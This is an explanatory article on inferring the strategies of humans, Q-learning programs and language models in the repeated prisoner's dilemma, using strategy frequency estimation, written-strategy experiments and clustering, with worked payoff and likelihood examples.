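# Explaining black-box agents in strategic games by classifying their strategies

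## Strategies, and why learned agents are hard to predict

Strategy classification describes how an agent plays a game. A researcher compares the agent's recorded moves with the moves that several well-understood strategies would have made in the same positions, and reports which strategy comes closest. Economists developed the method for people in laboratory experiments. Researchers now also apply it to software that learned to play by trial and error and to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In both cases, nobody wrote the rule the software uses to pick its moves.

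In game theory, a game is strategic if each player's payoff depends on what the others do, as when two shops compete on price. Anyone who has to play against a learned agent, or regulate one, wants to know how it will respond to moves it has not yet encountered, and a record of its past moves is not enough to tell them.

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's next action for every possible history of the game. "Cooperate unless the other player has just defected" is a strategy because it covers even rounds that nobody has played, whereas "cooperate, cooperate, defect" only records three rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, last revised in 2025, describes a repeated game as a tree that branches at every round. A strategy covers every branching point, but any two strategies played together trace a single path, so someone who watches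 one game sees only that path. A trained agent's policy is the strategy it actually follows, in whatever form the computer stores it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on this method uses one game. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). They then see what the other chose, collect their payoffs and play again. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared learning programs with human players using these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

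| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R, R | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the treatment. When R was 40, a player facing a cooperator earned 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector earned 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defecting earned more whatever the opponent did, but two defectors earned 25 each, less than the 40 each that two cooperators earned.

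Repeating the game changes the calculation because the other player can respond in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. In laboratory experiments, δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round, which is mathematically much the same. When that probability is 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average.

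Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 50 once and 25 in every later round, which is worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ (50 − R)/25, so the threshold is 0.72 for R = 32, 0.4 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48. Kasberger and colleagues combined these three values of R with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. The threat is strong enough to support cooperation in all twelve combinations except R = 32 with δ = 0.5. If the threat works, the opponent never has to carry it out, so the part of the strategy that sustains cooperation never appears in the moves.

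### Six strategies in one table

A memory-k strategy depends only on both players' actions in the last k rounds. With one round of memory, there are four possible states: CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the opponent's. A memory-one strategy therefore consists of an opening move and a response to each state.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
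|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | either | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous action. It became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for ever. It needs to remember only the previous round, because once the player has defected, its own defection keeps it out of the CC state permanently.

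A player using win-stay-lose-shift counts payoffs of R and 50 as wins and payoffs of 25 and 12 as losses. It repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss, so it cooperates only when both players did the same thing last time. Win-shift-lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues found in their learning programs and named, cooperates only after both players defected. Its name fits the row less well, so the row is the safer guide. After DC, the player has just won 50 by defecting, and it defects again. A player that shifted every time would cooperate there, and would alternate between C and D whatever the opponent did.

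The rows differ most after a mistake, such as when two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the next round (DD) and then return to cooperation.

### What makes a trained agent a black box

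All six rows are rules that a person can read, but training need not produce such rules. The *Strategy index* of Axelrod, an open-source software library named after the tournament organiser, lists both kinds of strategy. One entry, which Morton Davis submitted to the first tournament, cooperates for ten rounds and after that defects if the opponent has ever defected. Another is a small neural network. Its inputs are 17 facts about the game so far, including the opponent's first two moves, each side's running totals of cooperations and defections, and the round number. The network multiplies these by learned weights, passes the results through ten intermediate units and combines them into one output. By the formula in the index, this takes 190 numbers, all of which can be inspected.

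Trained strategies of this sort are hard to predict without running them, because the network's 190 numbers do not give a general rule for when it cooperates. The Stanford entry calls such strategies "rather opaque" on the ground that one cannot easily calculate what they would do at a given moment, but a computer can run the network on any particular history and return the move at once.

Other agents are far larger. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two were open models from Meta, each with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The third was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model that they could reach only through the company's interface. Outside researchers can see a closed model's replies but not its parameters.

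Some learned agents are easier to understand. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each state, and picks the action with the higher estimate. With one round of memory, the table holds eight numbers, and anyone can read the policy directly from it. This makes such programs useful for checking whether a classification is correct.

### Counting the possibilities

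Even when strategies are readable, their number grows quickly with memory. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers k rounds can face 4^k different recent pasts. A deterministic strategy (one that never randomizes) chooses C or D for each past, so there are 2 to the power 4^k strategies, ignoring opening moves. One round of memory gives 4 pasts and 16 strategies, two rounds give 16 pasts and 65,536 strategies, and three give 64 pasts and about 1.8 × 10^19 strategies. A computer checking a billion of these a second would need over 580 years to check them all.

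Even in a very large set of strategies, some can be easy to understand. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to find about seven trillion memory-three strategies that restore cooperation when both players use them and never leave a player worse off than the opponent. They picked out one, CAPRI, whose 64 responses follow from five simple rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for one's own mistake, punish the other player's defection once, accept any offer to end mutual defection, and otherwise defect.

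Unlike CAPRI, most 64-entry tables have no short description. In any fixed code, fewer than one in a thousand of them can be described in under 54 bits, and writing out the whole table takes only 64. If training produces a typical table, no short and exact description of it exists. We can hope for a short explanation only if training tends to produce atypical tables, or if most of the 64 entries hardly matter in play.

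### On the path, off the path, and look-alikes

Many entries in the table hardly matter because play never reaches them. An agent's on-path behaviour is what it does in situations that arise in normal play, and its off-path behaviour is what it would do in any others. When two players use win-stay-lose-shift and make no mistakes, both cooperate in every round (CC), so three of the four responses in the table are never used. The Stanford entry gives a starker example, in which a player who would cooperate if the opponent cooperated in round fifteen makes the same moves against Always Defect as a player who would never cooperate.

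Strategies that produce the same moves in the games observed are observationally equivalent. Some equivalences are harmless. Kasberger and colleagues found programs that had learned grim trigger's four responses but had settled in a state other than CC (mutual cooperation). Such a program defects in every round. It would have to cooperate to return to CC, so no opponent can make it use its response to CC. Unless the program itself makes an error, it plays exactly like Always Defect, and the researchers classified it that way.

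Other equivalences last only as long as the opponent behaves. Against a player who always cooperates, Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all yield an unbroken run of C. Suppose the opponent now defects in round 4, or in rounds 4 and 5, and cooperates in all other rounds. Working through the state table gives these moves for rounds 5 to 8:

| Strategy | Opponent defects in round 4 | Opponent defects in rounds 4 and 5 |
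|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C C C C | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C | D D C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D | D D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | D D D D | D C C C |

If the opponent defects once, the response distinguishes Always Cooperate and tit-for-tat from the rest, but grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift still look identical. Those two differ only after both players defect in the same round (DD), which a single defection never causes. A second defection in a row does cause it, and all four strategies can then be told apart. Eight rounds with two well-placed defections are therefore more useful for identifying an agent's strategy than a thousand rounds against a steady cooperator.

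Probing an opponent can lower a player's score when the games count. The Stanford entry describes a tournament program, entered by Li, that tried to identify its opponent early and then play the best reply. Li had worked out a three-move opening that would distinguish a set of familiar strategies, but that opening began with a defection, which would have ruled out cooperation with a grim-trigger player. The program instead opened with six rounds of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between strategies that never defect first, so the program could not identify and exploit unconditional cooperators. Li correctly guessed that few of them would enter, and the program won.

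### A short list in place of a full description

In the cases that follow, researchers fix a short list of strategies that people understand, called the candidate set, and then test which one best fits the agent's moves, instead of trying to describe every possible policy. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argued for using this approach on learning programs. It noted that the number and complexity of possible strategies grow with the complexity of the program, and that a fixed list gets around this while giving results in the same terms as results for people. It used the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which economists had built to estimate what share of a population plays each strategy on such a list.

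The lists of candidate strategies are very short compared with the range of strategies they represent. The 2026 version of the study used 25 candidates for programs with up to three rounds of memory. Fontana and colleagues used eight kinds of strategy for their language models, chosen because they accounted for more than 75% of the samples in earlier experiments with people. That is a sensible way to choose a list for human players, but using it for a machine assumes that the machine plays roughly as people do, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Some strategy on the list will also always fit best, even when none fits well.

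How much a well-fitting label explains depends on whether it is meant to summarize past moves or predict new ones. Suppose a researcher labels an agent "tit-for-tat" after it has played a hundred rounds against opponents who always cooperated. The label accurately summarizes those hundred moves, but "Always Cooperate" would be just as accurate and simpler. "Tit-for-tat" also predicts that the agent will defect right after an opponent's first defection and cooperate again as soon as the opponent does. The hundred rounds contain no evidence for that prediction, which can only be tested by having an opponent defect.

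If the prediction holds for every history anyone tries, the researcher has good reason to think that the agent's policy is tit-for-tat, but still does not know how the agent chooses its moves. A one-line program that copies the opponent's last move would pass every such test. So would a Q-learning program whose payoff estimates happen to favour C, D, C and D in the four states, even though it has no rule for copying. Changing the payoffs and resuming training could reveal the difference, because the Q-learning program might switch to the strategy in another row of the table, while the one-line program would keep copying.

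## Human players in the laboratory: estimating strategies from moves

An economist who runs a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory can record every choice a person makes, but not the rule behind the choices. The simplest summary is the cooperation rate, the percentage of choices that were cooperative, but groups with different strategies can have the same rate. It can be 50% in a group where half the people always cooperate and half always defect, and also in a group of tit-for-tat players who have slipped into taking turns defecting. A newcomer would do best to defect against everybody in the first group, while one who cooperated steadily in the second would soon have a cooperating partner.

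The economist Reinhard Selten suggested in 1967 that experimenters ask people for a complete strategy instead of a single move. Other researchers preferred to let people play undisturbed and infer their strategies from their moves afterwards. By the 1990s some were using finite mixture models to do this for simpler games. These models treat each person as one of several types and estimate how common each type is. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) built a finite mixture model for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that became the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM).

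Their data came from 266 undergraduates at New York University. The payoffs, including the three values of R, were those given earlier, and the probability of another round was 0.5 or 0.75. When a game ended, the computer paired each student with a new partner at random, so each student played between 23 and 77 games in a session. The researchers chose six candidate strategies for their importance in the theoretical literature: Always Defect, Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, and a strategy that answers a defection with two rounds of defection, then returns to cooperation.

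### The likelihood of one player's moves

SFEM starts from the assumption that people make mistakes. A player who uses strategy s takes the action that s prescribes with probability σ, and the other action with probability 1 − σ, independently in each round. To score a strategy, the researcher goes through the game round by round, works out what s would have prescribed given everything that had actually happened so far, and counts the matches. If m of the player's n moves match, the likelihood of the moves under s is

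L(s) = σ^m × (1 − σ)^(n − m)

Suppose that the opponent plays C, D, C, C, D, that the player plays C, C, D, C, C, and that σ is 0.9.

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 5 | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The player** | C C D C C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.9^4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 |
| Always Defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.00009 |

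If the three strategies are equally common, the probability that this player uses tit-for-tat is 0.59 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, or about 90%. Always Cooperate accounts for nearly all of the remaining 10%.

Tit-for-tat and Always Cooperate prescribe different actions only in round 3 of the five, so only that move distinguishes them. It multiplies the odds by σ/(1 − σ), which is 9. Always Defect differs from tit-for-tat in four rounds, so the odds against it are 9^4, or 6,561 to 1.

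### From one player to a group

Equal shares were only a convenient assumption. In practice the researcher estimates the shares from the whole group. Let p(s) be the share of people who use strategy s. Since nobody knows which strategy player i uses, the likelihood of that player's moves is an average over the candidate set, weighted by the shares:

L_i = Σ_s p(s) × L_i(s)

A computer then searches for the shares and the value of σ that maximize Σ_i ln L_i, the sum of the logarithms over all players. With six candidate strategies, there are six free numbers, σ and five of the shares. The sixth share follows because the shares add up to one. At the maximum, each strategy's share equals the probability that a player uses it, averaged over all players.

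The estimate for one person therefore depends on everybody else. If 80% of the group were unconditional cooperators and only 10% played tit-for-tat, the five moves in the example would make tit-for-tat 53% likely for this player, because a slip by one of the many cooperators would be almost as good an explanation. If both the player and the opponent repeated their moves in a second game, the probability would rise to 91%. This second figure relies on another assumption of the method, that people keep the same strategy from game to game. To make that assumption more plausible, Dal Bó and Fréchette used only games that began after 110 rounds of play, when behaviour was more likely to have settled.

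### What people play

The table shows their estimates, as percentages of players. The last row gives the break-even belief, which Dal Bó and Fréchette also calculated.

| | δ = 0.5, R = 32 | δ = 0.5, R = 40 | δ = 0.5, R = 48 | δ = 0.75, R = 32 | δ = 0.75, R = 40 | δ = 0.75, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 92 | 78 | 53 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
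| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 56 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| *Break-even belief* | *none* | *72* | *38* | *81* | *27* | *16* |

The break-even belief helps to explain why the shares vary so much. A player choosing between grim trigger and Always Defect might expect the opponent to use one of the two. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, grim trigger earns a total of 160 against grim trigger and 87 against Always Defect, while Always Defect earns 125 against grim trigger and 100 against itself. Grim trigger is then the better choice if the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above 13/48, or 27%, which is the break-even belief. When R is 32, the break-even belief is 81%. Always Defect is generally more common in treatments with a higher break-even belief, though it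 is more common in the treatment at 72% than in the one at 81%.

Always Defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80% of the data. The estimates for the other strategies are rough. In the treatment where grim trigger has a 27% share, its standard error is 20 percentage points. But the fit is good. Dal Bó and Fréchette reported noise as a parameter γ. Under the usual logistic model of errors, σ = 1/(1 + e^(−1/γ)), so their six estimates of γ correspond to σ between 0.86 and 0.97.

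Later experiments found more grim trigger but otherwise similar results. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite a 2018 review by Dal Bó and Fréchette that covered 17 treatments from five papers. In 15 of the treatments, Always Defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for most of the behaviour. People rarely use win-stay-lose-shift, which theorists like because it recovers from mistakes.

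Many of these studies used a longer candidate set, the 20 strategies that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published in 2012. They had studied games in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move at random. A defection may then be an accident, so it makes sense to overlook one. They drew up the list partly from what participants wrote in questionnaires after playing. It includes tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and versions of other strategies that punish later or for longer. Kasberger and colleagues note that none of the 20 needs more than three rounds of memory.

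### The answer depends on the list

Adding strategies to the list can change the result for the same moves. In the five-round example, win-stay-lose-shift would have prescribed C, C, D, D, C, which matches four of the player's moves. Grim trigger would have prescribed C, C, D, D, D, which matches three. With both on the list and equal shares again, the probability of tit-for-tat drops from 90% to 81%. Leaving the correct strategy off the list distorts the result more. If the list held only Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the same player would be classified as an unconditional cooperator with a probability of 99.9%.

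Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make this objection using a list of two strategies, Always Defect and tit-for-tat. Everybody will be assigned to one of the two groups even if nobody plays either strategy. The fit parameter, σ, offers some protection. For the player in the example, the best value of σ is 1 if tit-for-tat is on the list and 0.8 if it is not. But 0.8 is still well above chance, and a researcher who saw only that number could easily attribute the imperfect fit to the player's carelessness.

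Two reasonable lists of strategies, applied to the same real moves, have given incompatible accounts of what most people were doing. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber applied their list to one treatment from the 2011 experiment and estimated that 55% of the students played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, reanalysed four experiments with a list that allowed for randomizing. According to Romero and Rosokha, Breitmoser classified 90% of the students in the same treatment as playing a single strategy called semi-grim. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and randomizes if exactly one player defected, cooperating with the same probability whichever player it was.

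### Short games identify little

With a continuation probability of 0.5, half of all games end after the first round, and the average length in the 2011 experiment was 1.96 rounds. Five of the six candidate strategies open with C, so a one-round game cannot distinguish between those five. At 0.75 the average was still only 4.42 rounds, and two cooperative players spend most of those rounds in mutual cooperation, during which tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Always Cooperate make the same moves. This is why the estimates for grim trigger are so imprecise in the treatments where people cooperate most.

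Short games can also make a fit look better than it is. Backhaus and Breitmoser discuss the 2018 review's result that five deterministic strategies account exactly for 84% of choices in games longer than one round, if players may change strategy between games. The five are Always Cooperate, Always Defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat, which is tit-for-tat that opens with defection. In a two-round game, three of the four possible pairs of moves match at least one of these strategies whatever the opponent does, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would fit perfectly in 75% of such games.

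*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people studied records of play and built strategies to fit them. They were good at recognizing unconditional and punishing strategies, but when several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. SFEM has no built-in bias toward punishing strategies. If two candidates prescribe the same moves throughout the data, any division of their joint share fits equally well, so the estimate for each is arbitrary.

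Strategies are easier to identify when each person plays many games, because each new partner is another chance to see how that person responds to a defection. Extra games help less in telling apart strategies that differ only in states people rarely reach.

### Asking players to write their strategies down

The most direct check of SFEM is to find out what strategies people are using and see whether it recovers them from their moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette designed an experiment to do this in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019). People first played normally, then specified a strategy by choosing an action for the opening and for each of the four states. At first the computer only displayed the action their strategy prescribed, and players could overrule it or revise the strategy. In the last phase the computer played the strategy for them, so a badly written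 strategy reduced their earnings.

*Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023) lists six treatments from this study, with 672 players in all. R was 32 or 48, and the continuation probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. Most people specified Always Defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the same three that SFEM had found. When the menu also offered versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger with longer memories, 91% still chose a memory-one strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that statistical methods can recover strategies from moves fairly well, though not under all conditions. They also found that if a strategy people use is missing from the list, its share goes to a related one, much as tit-for-tat's share went to Always Cooperate in the example above.

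Almost all the strategies offered in that experiment were deterministic, so it could not show whether people would rather randomize. Romero and Rosokha's experiment could show this because players at Purdue University used sliders to set their percentage chance of cooperating, from 0 to 100, on the opening move and in each state. This gave them 101^5 possible strategies, about 10.5 billion. R was 32 and the continuation probability was 0.95. Of 158 participants, 124 passed a quiz on the rules and played 60 games: ten by hand, ten with a strategy they could overrule, and two blocks of 20 in which the computer played the strategy for them. Players could revise their strategy between those two blocks.

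In the last block, 83 of the 124 strategies (67%) involved some randomizing and 39 were deterministic. All but two of those 39 were exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Always Defect. So about 30% of the players picked one of three familiar strategies out of 10.5 billion, and about another 25% came close to one of them. The most common kind of truly random strategy was a softened tit-for-tat. A typical one cooperated with probability 100% in the opening, 95% after CC, 25% after CD, 60% after DC and 10% after DD.

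Romero and Rosokha then set the written strategies aside and ran SFEM on the moves alone, using the list of 20. SFEM correctly identified tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Always Defect as the most common strategies, but it overestimated tit-for-tat because the list lacked the softened version that some players had written. When Romero and Rosokha replaced the list with Breitmoser's six strategy types, semi-grim was the most common, at 35%, although no player had written it. Even with a tolerance of 25 percentage points for each probability, only 10 of the 124 strategies would have qualified as semi-grim.

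They traced the error to two features of the semi-grim model. It left out the opening move, so it could fit people who began with either C or D. It also had a free parameter for play after CD and DC, which came up in only about 20% of rounds. In the other 80%, after CC or DD, semi-grim does what tit-for-tat and grim trigger do. By adjusting that one parameter, the model could therefore fit several kinds of players well even if none of them used semi-grim. More players from the grim-trigger group than from any other were labeled semi-grim.

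### Do people randomize?

Backhaus and Breitmoser have since addressed part of this problem. They reanalysed 12 experiments with about 145,000 decisions and included the opening move. Their preferred model consists of defectors and two types of semi-grim player who differ in how often they open with C. It fitted significantly better than all 1,046 combinations of mostly deterministic strategies they compared it with, including some that let players change strategy between games. They also tested a version that fixed the probability of cooperating in advance at 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after a lone defection and 0.1 after mutual defection. This version still did at least as well as the best deterministic combination, so a flexible parameter cannot fully explain semi-grim's success.

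Deterministic strategies have trouble explaining how often people cooperate after CD, when the player has cooperated and the opponent has defected. In the raw averages from the second halves of the sessions, people cooperated 97% of the time after CC, 33% after CD, 38% after DC and 4% after DD. A mixed population could explain the figure for DC, since tit-for-tat cooperates there and grim trigger defects. But tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all defect after CD, and Always Cooperate is too rare to account for the 33%. SFEM's errors cannot account for it either, because σ is the same in every state, and an error rate that fits the 3% of defections after CC is far too low.

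Longer memory could explain the apparent randomizing. Someone who plays tit-for-two-tats forgives the first defection and retaliates after the second, which looks like randomizing to a researcher who considers only the previous round. Romero and Rosokha ran further sessions in which players could write rules that used up to eight past rounds. Players could also choose a definite action with a button, because 99 of the slider's 101 positions had meant randomizing. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but players replaced some of their random rules with deterministic ones that had longer memories. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that their checks with two rounds of memory support the simpler model, and that randomizing can also produce moves that look like longer memory.

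They also object to written strategies as evidence, because a player who commits to one strategy for 20 games spreads the risk over hundreds of rounds and might write a riskier strategy than they would follow move by move. In their example, a slightly cautious person would refuse to pay $4 for a ticket with an even chance of $10 or nothing, but would pay over $99 for 20 such tickets together. Behaviour did change in the Purdue experiment, where cooperation after CD was 35% when people played by hand and fell to 17% and then 12% in the two automatic blocks. Romero and Rosokha agree that incentives may have played a part, but they also point to learning and to the extra thought that writing a strategy requires. Between the two blocks, 48 players made their strategies less random and 24 made them more so, and the less random strategies generally earned more. Romero and Rosokha (2019), *A Model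 of Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar pattern in simulated learners, which could settle on any memory-one probabilities but ended up close to Always Defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

There is strong evidence that people often act unpredictably after a lone defection, but much weaker evidence that most cooperative players are semi-grim, since so few people wrote a strategy like it when they had the chance. "Randomize" may also be the wrong word for how players choose. Backhaus and Breitmoser say that players usually see their choices as deliberate, and that a random strategy is only the best description available to an outside observer.

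The dispute matters for prediction because the two strategies lead to different play after an accidental defection. Two tit-for-tat players will take turns defecting. If the players instead use semi-grim, and each cooperates with probability 0.3 after a round in which only one defected, they will both cooperate in the next round with probability 0.09, both defect with probability 0.49, and otherwise face the same situation again. They are therefore more than five times as likely to move to mutual defection as to return directly to mutual cooperation.

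### Grouping players without a list

Heller and Tubul classified players without using a candidate set of strategies. They took 1,734 players from the same 12 experiments and described each by five numbers: how often the player cooperated in opening rounds, and how often after CC, CD, DC and DD. Each player became a point in a five-dimensional cube, with the deterministic memory-one strategies at its corners. They then grouped the points using k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researcher has to choose k, and they chose five because adding more clusters improved the fit only slightly.

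All five centres turned out to lie fairly close to corners that economists already had names for:

| Nearest named strategy | Share of players | How the cluster differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 30% | Slightly more cooperation after the player's own C |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | Sometimes repeats the player's own last action instead of copying the opponent's |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 20% | The same |
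| Grim trigger | 20% | Sometimes opens with D, and sometimes forgives a lone defection |
| Always Cooperate | 5% | Somewhat less cooperation after any defection |

This is good independent support for the lists economists had been using, because the algorithm does not favour the corners. The differences in the right-hand column are systematic, but SFEM treats every departure from a strategy as a random error, equally likely in any state.

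Heller and Tubul measured how much the differences matter on a scale called completeness. A model that gives every move a 50% chance scores 0%. A model that uses each player's own cooperation frequency after each history scores 100%, the best any memory-one description can do. The five named strategies, each with its own error rate, scored 77.8%, and the five clusters scored 85.3%. Expanding the named strategies to all 32 deterministic memory-one strategies raised their score only to 81%, so adding more exact rules improved the fit less than using five approximate ones. The comparison somewhat favors the clusters, because they have 25 adjustable numbers where the five named strategies have five error rates, and because Heller and Tubul measured the fit on the same players whose moves had determined the clusters. The gap was also smaller in the second half of the games, when people played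 more consistently.

Unlike SFEM, clustering treats a frequency based on four moves as if it were as reliable as one based on four hundred. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each toss a fair coin four times. When they clustered these people by how often they got heads, the algorithm always found at least three types, including one that got heads about 15% of the time and another about 85%. A mixture model, which accounts for the small number of tosses, correctly found a single type. Small samples are a real concern in the experiments because lone defections are rare. Heller and Tubul found that 32% of their players never met at least one of the four states, and filled each gap with the player's overall cooperation rate. Backhaus and Breitmoser also read the clusters differently. In their view, every cluster except the defectors is closer to semi-grim than to any deterministic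 strategy.

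## Q-learning agents with one round of memory: labels checked against the true policy

The table inside a Q-learning program is a better check on SFEM than the strategies people write down, because writing them down may change how people play. Kasberger and colleagues classified trained programs from their moves alone, as if they were people, and then compared the labels with the tables.

### How Q-learning works

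A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions yield the highest long-run payoff. It keeps a table with a row for each of the four states and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total payoff, with later payoffs discounted by δ, from taking action a in state s and then always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

In each round the program acts, receives a payoff π and arrives in a new state s′. It then changes the one entry it has just used:

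new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, ·)]

The square brackets hold a new estimate, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the better action in the new state. The learning rate, α, sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose that δ is 0.95, α is 0.15 and every entry is 500, the discounted value of endless mutual defection (25/0.05). The program cooperates after DD, the opponent defects, and the program receives 12. The new estimate is 12 + 0.95 × 500 = 487, so the entry for cooperating after DD falls to 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × 487 = 498.05. Defecting after DD now has the higher value, because the other seven entries are still 500.

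A program that always took the better-looking action might never discover that the other one had improved. With probability ε it therefore explores, which means that it picks an action at random. In the experiment ε started at 1 and shrank exponentially, falling below 1% after about 9,000 rounds. From then on the program almost always takes the action with the higher entry. For example, two programs that have both learned win-stay-lose-shift, and have estimated its value perfectly, would hold these entries when R is 48 and δ is 0.95:

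| Last round | Cooperate | Defect | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 960.0 | 940.2 | C |
| CD | 902.2 | 937.0 | D |
| DC | 902.2 | 937.0 | D |
| DD | 960.0 | 940.2 | C |

### The experiment

In each of the twelve treatments, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of new programs, each of which played only its partner. Training ended when neither policy had changed in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then froze the tables and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. In the main version, α was 0.15, and random exploration alone was enough to make a program use each table entry about 20 times.

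Earlier laboratory studies had covered eight of the twelve treatments with human players. For the other four (R of 40 or 48 with δ of 0.90 or 0.95), the researchers recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. The participants played up to 15 games each, changed partners after every game, and earned €22.54 on average.

The researchers sorted the trained programs by which of the 16 possible forms their tables took, with two exceptions. They counted grim-trigger tables that had settled outside mutual cooperation as Always Defect, for the reason given earlier. They also counted a table that defects only after DD as Always Cooperate if play had settled outside DD, since such a program keeps cooperating and never reaches DD. The sorting ignores the opening move, so tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection, share one label.

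### Forcing agents to make mistakes

SFEM can separate strategies that look alike in steady cooperation only if a player defects. People sometimes defect, by accident or on purpose. Trained agents that have stopped exploring always follow their policies, so a pair that has settled into cooperation keeps cooperating, and recording more rounds does not help SFEM tell their strategies apart.

Kasberger and colleagues created the missing evidence by having each trained pair play 50 more rounds. Three times during these rounds, they forced one program to take the opposite action to the one its policy specified. The first forced deviation came at a random round near round 20, and the other two came soon afterwards. They applied SFEM only to the moves of the partner, which followed its own policy throughout.

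Here is what the partner does if both programs follow the same strategy, have been cooperating, and one of them defects in round 20:

| Both programs' strategy | Partner's moves in rounds 21 to 24 |
|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | D C D C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | D C C C |

A single deviation is enough to separate all four. It distinguishes grim trigger from win-stay-lose-shift because the program that deviated returns to its own strategy and also defects in round 21, producing the DD state, in which the two strategies differ. Against a steady cooperator, a single defection could not distinguish them.

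### Where the labels and the tables disagree

Kasberger and colleagues ran SFEM with 25 candidate strategies: the 20 that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had listed for people, win-shift-lose-shift, and four variants. They found only "few and minor differences" from the tables. SFEM's shares for win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift, the strategies that distinguish programs from people, are within half a percentage point of the true shares in all twelve treatments.

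The fit is worst at δ = 0.90 and R = 32. Reading the tables leaves 23.2% of programs outside the named strategies, while SFEM leaves 10.7%. But these two figures do not measure the same thing. A more detailed breakdown of the SFEM estimates shows that 9.9 of the 10.7 points are suspicious tit-for-tat, which the table-readers had counted as tit-for-tat. Moving those points to the same label gives the last column:

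| δ = 0.90, R = 32 | Read from tables (%) | SFEM as reported (%) | SFEM, both tit-for-tats together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 67.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5.3 | 3.7 | 13.6 |
| Always Cooperate | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Alternate between C and D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
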